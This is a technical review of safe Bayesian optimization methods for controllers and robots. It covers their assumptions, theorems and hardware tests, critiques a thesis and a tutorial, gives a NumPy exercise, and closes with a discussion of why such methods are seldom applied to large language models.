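
The hardware test tuned six gains of an electric motor together, in five runs of 100 trials. The best controller that SafeCtrlBO found reduced the overshoot in speed from 11.8 to 1.0 radians per second and the settling time from 0.30 to 0.28 seconds. (These measurements are a better guide than the paper's performance scores, which do not match its printed formula.)

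Wang and colleagues say that SafeCtrlBO did this safely, and they report no harm to the motor, but the algorithm violated its thresholds 39 times. A version of SafeOpt for many parameters also had 39 violations, and a similar version of StageOpt had 61. According to the appendix, most of SafeCtrlBO's violations concerned the performance threshold, which was not a safety limit. The appendix also says that the limit on steady-state error, the difference between the motor's final speed and its target, was not a safety limit. Yet the main text introduces this limit as a safety function that keeps the motor stable.

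SafeCtrlBO's theory does not remove the effect of dimension either. The theorem says that the number of trials needed for the expansion stage is proportional to

(β √d / ε)^d,

where d is the number of parameters. With β = 5.7 and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 6,500 for two parameters and about 4 × 10²² for ten. As with SafeOpt's own bound, a real search may finish much sooner, but the theorem gives no useful assurance that it will.

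| Method | Most parameters in tests | What the theory still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| StageOpt | 2 in simulation; electrode patterns for one patient | Safety and the best reachable value, on a grid |
| LineBO | About 100; 24 on a machine with a safety constraint | Safety |
| Information-theoretic selection | 6, along lines | Safety; full exploration of a finite set |
| LoS-GP-UCB | 10 | Safety, from limits on slope and noise |
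| SafeCtrlBO | 10 in simulation; 6 on a motor | Safety and exploration, after a number of trials that grows exponentially with dimension |

Except for LoS-GP-UCB, all of these safety guarantees require valid confidence intervals, and so a norm bound.

### Reaching a separate safe region

Better scaling does not help SafeOpt cross an unsafe gap, such as the valley in the running example. Crossing one means trying an input that has not been certified as safe. This can be acceptable if each trial takes time, as a drone flight does, and someone can stop it before anything goes wrong.

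*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) builds a search on this idea. SafeOpt treats a trial as a black box that receives controller parameters and returns a score. GoSafe also monitors the system's state, such as its position and speed, throughout the run. If the state approaches the edge of the region from which known backup controllers can recover, GoSafe switches to one that is safe from that state.

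GoSafe begins like SafeOpt, with certified parameters and the usual starting state. It then starts runs from other states to learn which controllers are safe there. It tries uncertified parameters only after collecting these backups. If such a run finishes without an intervention, GoSafe adds the parameters to the safe set and explores around them as SafeOpt would. If it has to intervene, it records the failure and may try the same parameters again once it has more backups.

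In the hardware test, GoSafe tuned two controller gains for a Furuta pendulum. After 20 ordinary SafeOpt trials and 100 trials to learn backups, it began to test uncertified gains. It had to interrupt most of these runs, but eventually found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole did not fall in any run.

For comparison, an ordinary constrained optimizer found a similar controller after only 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 and 7 times, respectively. Baumann and colleagues gave this optimizer a lengthscale ten times longer to speed up its exploration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backups, but it does show how many extra trials safe learning can require. If falls don't damage the pendulum, the faster method would be the sensible choice.

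### Collecting backups from ordinary runs

Starting runs from many different states is impractical for a complex robot. If its state consists of six numbers, a grid with only ten values for each has a million starting states. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using every state the robot passes through during a safe run.

Suppose a controller takes the robot safely from its starting state through a series of other states. If the future depends only on the present state, the same controller could also take over safely at any of those states, because the robot would follow the rest of the same path. A single run with 500 state measurements therefore provides 500 states from which that controller can serve as a backup.

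During a run with uncertified parameters, GoSafeOpt checks each new state x against its stored pairs of a controller a and a state xₛ. It lets the run continue if at least one pair satisfies

ℓ(a) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here ℓ(a) is the lower bound on the safety of the backup controller, with the threshold at zero. Lₓ limits how much safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. For example, suppose the backup stays at least 8 cm from a wall, Lₓ is 2 and the robot can move at most 1 cm between measurements. The run may continue while the robot is within 3 cm of the stored state, because 2 × (3 + 1) = 8.

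The term Ξ makes the switch to the backup safe. When a state fails the test, the previous state must have passed it, and the robot has moved at most Ξ since then. The earlier test already allowed for that movement, so the backup can still keep the robot safe. The same margin covers the time between measurements, when the state is unobserved.

The method adds several assumptions to SafeOpt's:

- Sensors measure the whole state, and the future depends on nothing else.
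- The system is deterministic, so a sudden gust of wind is outside the theory.
- Safety depends on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance from an obstacle, and not on damage that accumulates.
- The user knows Lₓ and Ξ.

Under these assumptions, every run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. GoSafeOpt is guaranteed to find the global optimum only if the search at some point has safe parameters from which ordinary expansion can reach the optimum. If the best controller takes the robot through states far from any earlier safe run, GoSafeOpt will keep interrupting that controller and never identify it as safe.

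In a robot arm simulation that Sukhija and colleagues call an eight-dimensional problem, GoSafeOpt tuned only two parameters, and the other six dimensions were the controller's state. In 200 trials, SafeOpt found nothing better than its starting controller, while GoSafeOpt found several separate safe regions and a much better controller. GoSafeOpt was safe in 99.9% of cases on average, compared with 100% for SafeOpt.

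The failures occurred during ordinary expansion in a newly found region, not during the risky runs with a backup. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that the constraint was less smooth in the new region. This is a weakness of jumping to a distant region, because the user may have chosen the kernel and Lipschitz constant from experience near the original seed.

Sukhija and colleagues tuned three parameters for moving an object around a wall with the real arm. GoSafeOpt made 50 trials in each of three runs, with no violations, and found better parameters than a version of SafeOpt for larger problems. The system checked the backup condition 100 times per second and steered the arm away when it came too close to the wall. The researchers could not show that the better parameters lay in a separate safe region, so the test is stronger evidence that GoSafeOpt can interrupt trials safely than that it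 can reach separate safe regions.

### Safe places with no way back

In the methods described so far, every trial starts afresh, usually from the same state. A vehicle exploring unknown terrain can't reset between moves, so each move determines where it can go next. The standard model of this situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. SafeMDP, an algorithm from 2016, extends SafeOpt to MDPs in which the explorer knows where each action leads but not which states are safe.

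According to Turchetta and colleagues, SafeMDP visits a state only if the state's safety value is high enough, a safe path leads to it, and a safe path leads from it back to the states already known to be safe.

Suppose a vehicle starts at A in the following terrain, where the numbers are lower bounds on safety and the threshold is 0:

```
A  0.9    B  0.5    C  0.4
D  0.3    E -0.2    F -0.1
G  0.2    H -0.4    I  0.3
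```

The vehicle can move horizontally or vertically between neighbouring cells, except from G up to D, where the slope is too steep to climb.

Six cells have a lower bound above the threshold: A, B, C, D, G and I. The vehicle may visit only A, B, C and D. It cannot reach I without passing through F or H, and it cannot certify either as safe. It could reach G from D, but the only way out would be through H. A method that checked only the safety of individual cells would let the vehicle enter G and become trapped.

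Now suppose a measurement at C raises the lower bound at F to 0.1. The vehicle can then visit F and go through it to I. If a measurement at I raises the lower bound at H to 0.1, the vehicle can also visit H. It can now leave G through H, I, F and C, so G becomes acceptable although nothing about G itself has changed. Only E is still excluded.

GoOSE also works in MDPs and applies these conditions more efficiently. Suppose the states form a chain of length m, and the lower bound at each state is high enough to certify the next as safe. SafeMDP extends its safe set by one step per round, so it needs m − 1 rounds to certify the whole chain. GoOSE needs only one round because it repeats the calculation within the round until no new states are added. It also explores towards the states the task requires, while SafeMDP is designed to learn the entire safe region.

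### Learning how the system moves

SafeMDP requires the explorer to know the effect of every action. If these effects are also unknown, a Gaussian process can model the system's dynamics, meaning how its next state depends on its current state and the action. If the state consists of several numbers, such as position and speed, each has its own Gaussian process.

A dynamics model learns more from each run than SafeOpt does. SafeOpt reduces a five-second flight to a score and perhaps a few constraint values. If sensors record the state 100 times per second, the same flight gives a dynamics model 500 examples of how the drone moves. The model can then predict the outcome of a controller that nobody has flown.

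However, small errors in the dynamics model can build up over a run. Suppose the model is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, and the system multiplies existing errors by 1.1. After 50 steps, the predicted state may be off by as much as 11.6. If the system instead multiplies errors by 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1. A dynamics model is therefore most useful for safe planning when the controller reduces deviations or the planned run is short.

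One way to allow for these errors is to choose a controller that remains safe under the worst dynamics consistent with the data. Vignola, Lee and colleagues note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that finding this worst case is generally intractable, so earlier methods rely on approximations that lose the original guarantee. Their method, SBSRL, draws a finite number of possible dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that meets the safety limit under all of them.

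The argument for safety is that if one of the sampled functions is close enough to the truth, a policy that is safe under all of them with some margin is also safe on the real system. SBSRL also requires each run to pass through states uncertain enough to provide new information. If the policy with the best predicted reward already does this, no extra exploration is needed.

SBSRL's safety requirement is milder than SafeOpt's. It keeps each run's expected cost, averaged over random disturbances and starting states, below a limit. If a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and the limit is 0.05, every run can have up to a 5% chance of a crash. There could then be five crashes in 100 runs on average, even if the guarantee holds.

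The theory assumes normally distributed disturbances, a sufficiently smooth model and a known bound B on the RKHS norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the user's initial model. The starting policy must be safe under every dynamics function within the initial error limits. This is stricter than SafeOpt, which only requires a starting setting that is safe on the actual machine.

The norm bound also determines how many functions SBSRL has to sample. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that one of them is within ζ of the truth everywhere, it is enough to draw

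M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

functions, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. The term φ(ζ) grows as the user demands a closer match. Take d = 4 and δ = 0.05, and suppose φ were zero, which makes the number as small as possible. With B = 2, the formula requires about 8,900 functions. With B = 5, it requires about 1.6 × 10²², more than any computer could handle. The sampling replaces the search for the worst case, but the user still needs a small and correct norm bound for the guarantee to be of practical use.

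Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples were enough for safe policies in practice, and that SBSRL explored safely and efficiently in simulation and on robot hardware. For control problems with many dimensions, they replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the safety proof does not cover.

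## Which tutorials, theses and courses teach the method, and what do they leave out?

The fullest account of SafeOpt for a learner is Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which covers the algorithm, its proofs and the drone flights. The tutorial by Stenger and colleagues is an easier starting point for someone who has never used Bayesian optimization, but it has only a short section on safe search. Both texts list the norm bound B among the assumptions, but neither shows how to find it for a real machine.

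### Background in the thesis

Berkenkamp wrote for researchers in control and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. Readers need linear algebra and probability, plus some control theory for the later chapters. There are no exercises.

In chapter 1, Berkenkamp names two causes of unsafe behaviour. Engineers may not know how a system will respond, or they may have given it the wrong objective. The thesis addresses the first, which Berkenkamp considers easier to analyse. Yet the drone's serious crash happened because the researchers had constrained the wrong quantity.

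Chapter 2 has 37 pages of background. To understand SafeOpt, a reader needs only section 2.6, on Gaussian processes and the RKHS, and two pages in section 2.8 that show a safe search in three pictures.

In Section 2.6, Berkenkamp calls a model well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its confidence intervals contain f at every input and in every round. Any other model that meets this condition could replace the Gaussian process. Berkenkamp mentions neural networks, whose intervals are hard to analyse, and suggests that a user may trust such a model enough to assume that it is well calibrated. This step is risky for a beginner, because the safety proof then depends on the assumption that is most in doubt.

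The same section contains a convenient way to choose the Lipschitz constant. In the running example, the value L = 10 came from the limit B · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)) on the difference between two values of f. If the user measures the distance between inputs by the square root alone, B can serve as L. With a multiplier of 2, the first trial in the running example then certifies the inputs from 0.22 to 0.38, one more grid point on each side than with L = 10 and ordinary distance. The user has one fewer number to supply, but a norm bound that is too low now makes the Lipschitz rule wrong as well.

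### SafeOpt in the thesis

In Chapter 3, Berkenkamp presents SafeOpt-MC, the version for several constraints. He explains the problem, the confidence intervals, the algorithm and its guarantee, then contexts, practical changes and the drone flights. Readers therefore learn the version with a Lipschitz constant in detail before they learn that the experiments did not use one.

In Appendix A, Berkenkamp proves safety and convergence through nine short lemmas and a few corollaries, each with its own proof, which makes this a good text for working through the guarantee line by line. The hardest part of the theory is proving that the confidence intervals are valid, and the appendix leaves this out. Berkenkamp refers to Abbasi-Yadkori and to Chowdhury and Gopalan for that proof.

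The algorithm in Berkenkamp's thesis contains two slips that anyone programming it would need to correct. One is in the test for expanders. The thesis defines e(x) as the number of uncertified inputs that a measurement at x could certify. The text correctly requires e(x) > 0, but the pseudocode has e(x) ≥ 0. Because a count is never negative, every safe input would pass the pseudocode's test, and the algorithm would always measure the most uncertain safe input, which is wasteful.

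The confidence multiplier is also inconsistent. Lemma 2 gives a formula for β as the full multiplier:

β = B + 4σ √(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ is the noise level and I is the information from the trials so far. Two pages later, the interval uses the square root of this β. The formula also lacks the division by the model's noise level that appears in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound. In the running example, the valid multiplier after one trial is 5.7. The formula in Lemma 2 gives 3.1, and a program that also takes the square root would use 1.8.

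The drone flights did not depend on this formula. Before describing them, Berkenkamp says that the theoretical multiplier may be "impractically conservative" and suggests using a constant instead. The reasoning also changes from frequentist to Bayesian here, since Berkenkamp justifies the constant "in the Bayesian setting" and describes the kernel as a prior belief about the function. The thesis gives the lengthscales, noise levels and prior variances used on the drone, but no value for B. A student could easily conclude that the flights tested the theorem.

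### The later chapters

In chapters 4 and 5, Berkenkamp covers programs that learn how a system moves. The main tool is a Lyapunov function v, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers v, the system approaches the target, as a marble that keeps losing height ends up at the bottom of a bowl. For mechanical systems, energy is often a suitable v.

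A Gaussian process model of the dynamics gives an upper bound on the value of v after the next step. Berkenkamp checks this bound on a grid of states:

upper bound on the next v < v(x) − L · κ.

Here κ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L limits how fast the change in v can vary between states. The margin L · κ covers the states between grid points.

Suppose v(x) = |x|, L = 3 and κ = 0.01. At x = 0.5, the upper bound must be below 0.47. At x = 0.02, it would have to be below −0.01, which is impossible because v is never negative. Under Berkenkamp's theorem, the system converges to the target itself, but a grid test of this kind can only show that it comes close.

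In chapter 5, the search starts with a controller that is stable near the target and uses new data to enlarge the region in which stability is certain. Berkenkamp proves full exploration for an idealized algorithm that can take measurements at any state in this region. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. The analysis again assumes a norm bound, this time on the error in the user's initial model of the dynamics. In the short concluding chapter, Berkenkamp lists open problems, including how to choose a suitable Gaussian process prior when there are many parameters.

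### A tutorial for engineers

Stenger and colleagues begin with a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright while moving to a series of new positions. The controller has four gains, but the example tunes only one so that the reader can see the whole search in a single graph. Each trial lasts 30 seconds and returns a cost that combines the deviations from the target with the control effort. Readers can run the example themselves with the accompanying code.

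The gain may lie anywhere between −10 and −2. After three random trials, the optimizer tries −10, the very edge of the range, because it expects low costs there and is still uncertain. It has found the best region by the tenth step. (The text also describes a visit to the region around 4, which lies outside the permitted range. This is presumably a misprint for −4.)

The example teaches ordinary Bayesian optimization well, but some of the habits it teaches are dangerous in a safe search:

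| Step | Advice for an ordinary search | What a safe search needs |
|---|---|---|
| First trials | A few more than the number of parameters, spread over the range | Only settings already known to be safe |
| Lengthscale and noise | Estimate them again as data arrive | Values fixed beforehand |
| Measurements | Rescale to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | A fixed scale that does not move the safety threshold |
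| Final answer | The tried setting with the best predicted mean | The certified setting with the best pessimistic estimate |

Stenger and colleagues recommend spreading out the first trials, except in safe searches. They give no such warning about rescaling, which can be just as harmful. In the running example, the first two measurements are 1.00 and 0.64, and rescaling them moves the threshold from 0 to about −4.6. The rescaled model has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, so with a multiplier of 2 its lower bound far from any trial is −2. This is well above the threshold, so the search would certify practically the whole range as safe, including the unsafe valley.

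The section on safe search describes the general procedure, which is to determine the safe set, choose the most promising input within it and run the trial, but does not explain expanders. A student who combined this description with the tutorial's formula for GP-UCB would get SAFE-UCB, which can get stuck beside a region of low but safe values.

The tutorial is more open about the assumptions than the thesis is. Stenger and colleagues note that the proven multipliers require a correct kernel and a known or estimated norm bound, and refer readers to Fiedler and colleagues for the details. They also recommend *Exploring Bayesian Optimization* by Agnihotri and Batra as an intuitive introduction to ordinary Bayesian optimization, and Garnett's 2022 textbook for the field's history and the rules for choosing the next trial.

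### Surveys for finding related methods

The survey by Kim and colleagues is most useful to readers who already know SafeOpt and want to see what else exists. It covers work from reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimization, active learning and evolutionary computing, which improves a population of candidate solutions by varying and selecting them. Its tables show which algorithms need a safe seed, how they predict safety and how many constraints they can handle.

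Kim and colleagues explain the safe set and expanders with the same formulas as Sui and colleagues. They describe the multiplier β only as a parameter that determines the width of the confidence interval. Their section on fundamental concepts omits the RKHS and the norm bound, so it doesn't explain what makes the intervals valid.

The wider scope does allow useful comparisons with other methods, such as violation avoidance, a 2009 method that assumes an untried input is as safe as the nearest input already tried. It needs no Lipschitz constant, kernel or norm bound. But if the running example started with only one successful trial, at 0.3, that trial would be the nearest to every input, so the method would predict that the whole range was safe.

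When a failed experiment returns no safety value, Kim and colleagues' survey simplifies by representing the failure as −1. This describes the optimization problem correctly, but it can break the assumptions of a Gaussian process. If the safety value falls from 0.01 at one grid point to −0.01 at the next, the recorded value drops from 0.01 to −1. With the running example's kernel, a drop this steep requires a norm of at least 20, even if the original function had a norm of only 2.

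*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) is a review for researchers who know either control theory or reinforcement learning and want a common language for both. It introduces the two fields side by side and provides an open-source set of simulated robots for comparing methods. No heading in its table of contents mentions Bayesian optimization, so the review is better for seeing how SafeOpt relates to other safe learning methods than for learning how it works.

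Their most helpful idea here is a scale of three safety levels. At level III, a system always satisfies its constraints. At level II, it satisfies each constraint with at least a chosen probability. At level I, the method only encourages safety, for example by penalizing violations or limiting their expected cost. LoSBO offers level III if its limits on slope and noise are correct, and SBSRL's limit on expected cost is level I.

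SafeOpt is closest to level II, but its guarantee is stronger than the definition requires. Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each moment separately, while SafeOpt's failure probability δ covers all trials of a run together. If a robot satisfies a constraint with 99% probability at each of 500 moments, and the moments are independent, the chance that it satisfies the constraint at all of them is below 1%.

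Readers who move between these texts also have to watch the symbols:

| | Berkenkamp | Kim and colleagues | Brunke and colleagues | Stenger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Maximize J | Maximize f | Minimize J | Minimize J |
| Safe when | c ≥ 0 | s ≥ h | c ≤ 0 | g ≤ g_max |
| What the method chooses | Parameters θ | Input x | Policy π | Parameters θ |

Schoellig co-examined the thesis and co-wrote both the robotics review and the tutorial, but the three texts differ. Copying a constraint from the robotics review into a program based on the thesis would reverse its meaning, so the program would treat dangerous settings as safe.

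### The software

The SafeOpt package includes the original 2015 algorithm, the drone version, and a version for larger problems that searches with swarms of candidate inputs. It uses GPy, a Python library for Gaussian processes, and can be installed with `pip install safeopt`. The documentation recommends starting with the interactive example notebooks, which also need the module ipywidgets. Berkenkamp's thesis links to videos of the drone flights.

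The documentation's front page has no advice on choosing a kernel, a multiplier or a norm bound. A student should look up these values in the notebook and set them explicitly before relying on a result.

### Successful runs teach too little

The only serious failure in the thesis chapter on SafeOpt comes from a missing constraint. Stenger and colleagues mention violations on a racing car, but their worked example is an ordinary search. Neither text works through a safe search that fails because the kernel or the norm bound is wrong. This is a serious gap, because a search with a wrong lengthscale can appear to work until the first unsafe trial. Fiedler and colleagues demonstrated such failures experimentally in 2024, but in a research paper that a newcomer may not read first.

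A newcomer could fill the gap by reading in this order:

1. Sections 2 and 3 of the tutorial by Stenger and colleagues, with the cart-and-pole code.
2. Section 2.6 of Berkenkamp's thesis and the summary of SafeOpt in section 2.8. (ETH Zurich offers *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* as an open-access download.)
3. The 2015 paper by Sui and colleagues, for the original algorithm and theorem.
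4. Chapter 3 and Appendix A of the thesis, with the corrections above.
5. The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, before trying the method on any real machine.

The surveys can wait until the reader has a particular problem that SafeOpt doesn't handle.

### An exercise with a wrong lengthscale

This exercise fits best between the fourth and fifth readings. The program below needs only Python and the numerical library NumPy. It applies SafeOpt to the running example. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone experiments, it certifies each input by its own lower bound and tests for expanders with a hypothetical measurement. It runs 1,000 searches of 20 trials each with the correct lengthscale of 0.2, then 1,000 more with a lengthscale of 0.4, and counts the searches that include at least one unsafe trial.

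```python
import numpy as np

D = np.linspace(0, 1, 101)

def k(a, b, ell):
    return np.exp(-(a[:, None] - b[None, :])**2 / (2 * ell**2))

f = k(D, np.array([0.3, 0.55, 0.8]), 0.2) @ np.array([1.70, -1.71, 1.81])

def has_violation(ell, beta, rng, trials=20):
    tried = [30]                              # the seed, x = 0.3
    y = [f[30] + 0.1 * rng.normal()]
    while len(tried) < trials:
        X = D[tried]
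        A = k(D, X, ell)
        W = np.linalg.solve(k(X, X, ell) + 0.01 * np.eye(len(X)), A.T)
        mean = W.T @ np.array(y)
        C = k(D, D, ell) - A @ W
        sd = np.sqrt(np.maximum(np.diag(C), 1e-12))
        lower, upper = mean - beta * sd, mean + beta * sd

        safe = lower >= 0
        safe[30] = True
        maximizer = safe & (upper >= lower[safe].max())

        # lower bounds if a measurement at x returned upper(x)
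        g = C / sd
        new_sd = np.sqrt(np.maximum(sd[:, None]**2 - g**2, 0))
        new_lower = mean[:, None] + beta * g - beta * new_sd
        expander = safe & (new_lower[~safe] >= 0).any(axis=0)

        width = np.where(maximizer | expander, sd, -1)
        x = np.argmax(width + 1e-6 * rng.random(101))   # random ties
        tried.append(x)
        y.append(f[x] + 0.1 * rng.normal())
    return (f[tried] < 0).any()

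for ell in (0.2, 0.4):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
    print(ell, sum(has_violation(ell, 2, rng) for _ in range(1000)))
```

With a lengthscale of 0.4, a first measurement of at least 1.036 certifies the input 0.49 as safe, although f is negative there. This happens in about 35% of searches, because the true value at the seed is 0.997 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two ends of the safe set are then equally uncertain, and the program picks one at random, so the second trial should be unsafe in about 17% of searches. The student can check this by setting `trials=2`. With the correct lengthscale, the first measurement would have to be at least 2.45 to certify 0.49, more than 14 standard deviations above the true value.

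Over 20 trials, the number of failures with the wrong lengthscale will be higher, because later trials can fail too. The correct lengthscale may also produce failures, since no proof supports a multiplier of 2 here. The lowest value of f in each search is worth recording along with the number of failures. At 0.49, f is only −0.008, while in the middle of the valley it is about −0.10, and on a real machine that difference could matter more than the number of failures.

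The student can then change the lengthscale to 0.1 and compare the best value each search finds. The first trial now certifies an area only half as wide as with the correct lengthscale, so the search needs more trials to reach the top of the left hill.

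## Why is the approach seldom applied to large learned models?

Researchers often use Bayesian optimization with language models, such as to search for better prompts, but they rarely require every trial to be safe. The closest exceptions adjust two numbers and eight numbers respectively, while the network otherwise stays fixed. The computation required is part of the reason, but the harder problem is that SafeOpt's guarantee depends on facts that nobody knows about a large model, such as how much its behaviour can change when one word of a prompt changes. Developers can also test many candidates on recorded data, where a bad trial harms nobody. Researchers have described several of these obstacles separately, but it is an inference that together they explain why the method is rarely used.

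### The closest existing cases

The nearest relative of SafeOpt in deep reinforcement learning is Provably Lifetime Safe Reinforcement Learning (PLS). Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) developed it for simulated robots in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. PLS begins with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on recorded runs. The network takes as inputs a target for the total reward in a run and a target for the total safety cost. The actual cost may be far higher or lower than its target, so a user can't rely on entering the safety limit as the target cost. PLS therefore leaves the network unchanged and searches over the two targets. Like StageOpt, it first expands the safe set, using a Lipschitz constant, and then looks for the highest reward inside it.

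PLS kept the average cost within the limit in all nine tasks of the main test, and in seven of them it achieved the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot ran in a circle, the same kind of network had a cost of 2.23 times the limit with the obvious targets and 0.77 times the limit with the targets that PLS found.

Most users of SafeOpt assume that a Gaussian process describes their function, but Wachi and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this assumption. They prove that as the number n of recorded runs grows, the gap between target and actual returns approaches a small bias plus a random draw from a Gaussian process, whose size shrinks like 1/√n. This result supports their confidence multiplier, which uses the Bayesian formula for random draws and needs no norm bound.

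The derivation assumes many recorded runs and a nearly deterministic system. It leads to a particular kernel, but the experiments used an ordinary squared exponential kernel instead. Because the randomness comes from which runs are in the dataset, the stated probability is an average over possible datasets and does not guarantee anything about one trained network. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur, because an accurate Gaussian process is not always feasible.

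For language models, the closest case is a training method called ZO-LBPG. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every version of the model tried during training to meet a limit on harm. This includes the slightly altered versions that the method uses only to find out which direction to move in. It has no Gaussian process. Instead it maximizes

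helpfulness + η · log(margin),

where the margin is the distance from the harm limit and η is a small positive number. The logarithm drops steeply as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the search away from the limit. A cap on the step size also prevents any update from using up more than half of the margin.

The researchers froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, and trained an add-on with only eight parameters. In three runs, they estimated that every version stayed within the limit, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A competing method that increases a penalty after each violation reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions broke the limit.

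This safety required about 157 million judgments per run to train eight parameters. In each of 300 steps, each of 256 simulated evaluators judged 1,024 responses for harmlessness and compared 512 pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The experiments also cannot have used the uncertainty widths from the theorem. In a smaller synthetic test, the printed formula gives a width of at least 42 for each margin, while the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. With that width, the algorithm could not have certified its own starting point. The proof therefore does not cover the cautious behaviour seen in the experiments, as is the case for most applications of SafeOpt.

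### What would the search vary?

SafeOpt needs an input x, and a large model offers several candidates. The entries in this table are inferences from SafeOpt's assumptions.

| Input x | Distance | Kernel and norm bound | Safe seed | Measure of harm | Does the system stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Easy to calculate, but a poor guide to behaviour | No known basis | The current model, if it is safe | Scores on a test set | Yes, with a fixed test set |
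| A prompt | Depends on how numbers represent the text | One word can reverse the behaviour | A prompt already in use | Scores on a test set | Until users adapt or the model changes |
| A few settings | Usually clear | Estimates are plausible | Conservative values | Test scores or recorded incidents | Often, for a while |
| Each action of an agent | Unclear across different situations | No known basis | Sometimes doing nothing | Harm may appear much later | No, because actions change the situation |

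A large model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a user gives a squared exponential kernel the same lengthscale for each of a billion weights. Changing every weight by one ten-thousandth of that lengthscale then lowers the kernel value to exp(−5), or 0.7%, so a trial of the original model gives almost no information about the slightly changed one. A much longer lengthscale avoids this, but it assumes that large changes to any small group of weights hardly matter. Distance can also overstate how much two models differ, because swapping two units inside a layer, together with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing any output.

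Prompts have no natural distance between them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of prompts as discrete and unordered, and notes that a language model acting as a safety filter is sensitive to small edits.

One way around this is to search over soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that a language model can take in place of words. A full soft prompt can have thousands of dimensions, according to *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025), so researchers search a much smaller space and let a model turn each point into a written instruction. The kernel described in *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) combines the similarity of two soft prompts with the similarity of the instructions they produce:

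k = λ · (soft-prompt similarity) + (1 − λ) · (instruction similarity),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) applies Bayesian optimization to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Soft prompts also require access to the model's weights, as *MoMHa* (2026) points out, which rules out models that a company offers only as an online service.

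A kernel that works well for finding good prompts may be useless for certifying them as safe. Suppose two prompts differ only by the word "not" and have a kernel value of 0.99, but the safety function f is 1 for one and −1 for the other. The norm of f must then be at least 14. A user who set the norm bound B to 2 would wrongly rule out such a reversal. With B = 14, knowing the first prompt's safety value exactly would not be enough to certify any prompt that has a kernel value of 0.99 with it, including harmless rewordings.

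Tuning a few numerical settings is much easier. *Improving LLM Performance Through Black-Box Online Tuning* (2026) describes SCOOT, a program that uses Bayesian optimization to tune the software that runs language models. SCOOT learns which settings are infeasible, but it does so in stress tests, and its limits concern the speed of replies, so a bad trial means a slow server.

For an agent, the input could be each action, such as a command on a computer. Whether an action is safe depends on everything that has happened before it, so the Gaussian process would need a kernel over whole situations as well as actions. The drone's flying speed was a single number with a lengthscale that engineers could discuss, but the state of a computer or the history of a conversation has no comparable scale. Doing nothing may be a safe seed, but trying it gives little information about which other actions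 are safe, and in some situations it causes harm.

### Faster computation does not supply the missing facts

Several of these difficulties are computational, and researchers have made progress on them. Searching all possible texts for the most promising candidate takes a great deal of computation. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by training a language model to propose each candidate with roughly the probability that it is the best one. The method's guarantee, like GP-UCB's, limits only regret.

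Safe Bayesian optimization can sometimes work in many dimensions. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) develops a safe search method for controlling models of muscles and bones, and also uses it to adjust nerve stimulation that produces human movement.

The confidence intervals widen far more slowly than the number of possible outputs grows. A language model's reply of 1,000 tokens (word pieces) can take about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms if there are 100,000 possible tokens. For random draws from a Gaussian process with δ = 0.05, the Bayesian formula gives a first-round multiplier of 4.0 for 101 inputs and 152 for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. No computer could check that many inputs, and intervals 38 times as wide would make the search very slow, but the formula still gives a finite answer.

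SafeOpt needs the right kernel and a norm bound, and neither more computing power nor a faster approximation of the Gaussian process can supply them. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the norm bound is hard to find even for a system with a few parameters.

### Neural networks in place of the Gaussian process

Neural networks can learn which features of a text or an image matter, so they are an obvious replacement for a hand-chosen kernel. A deep kernel keeps the Gaussian process but first passes each input through a network φ:

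k_deep(x, x′) = k(φ(x), φ(x′)).

*Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) trains a language model and a Gaussian process together in this way. On 19 chemistry problems, the combination searched better than a Gaussian process that used fixed features from a language model.

Training the network during the search removes the basis for SafeOpt's confidence intervals. The proof assumes a kernel fixed in advance and a bound on the norm of f under that kernel. Retraining the network after each trial changes the kernel, so the old bound no longer applies. Training may also give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar safe one. The model will then assign little uncertainty to the unfamiliar input and may certify it as safe.

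If the user freezes the network before the search, the proof applies again, but only if any two inputs with the same features are equally safe. The user still needs a norm bound.

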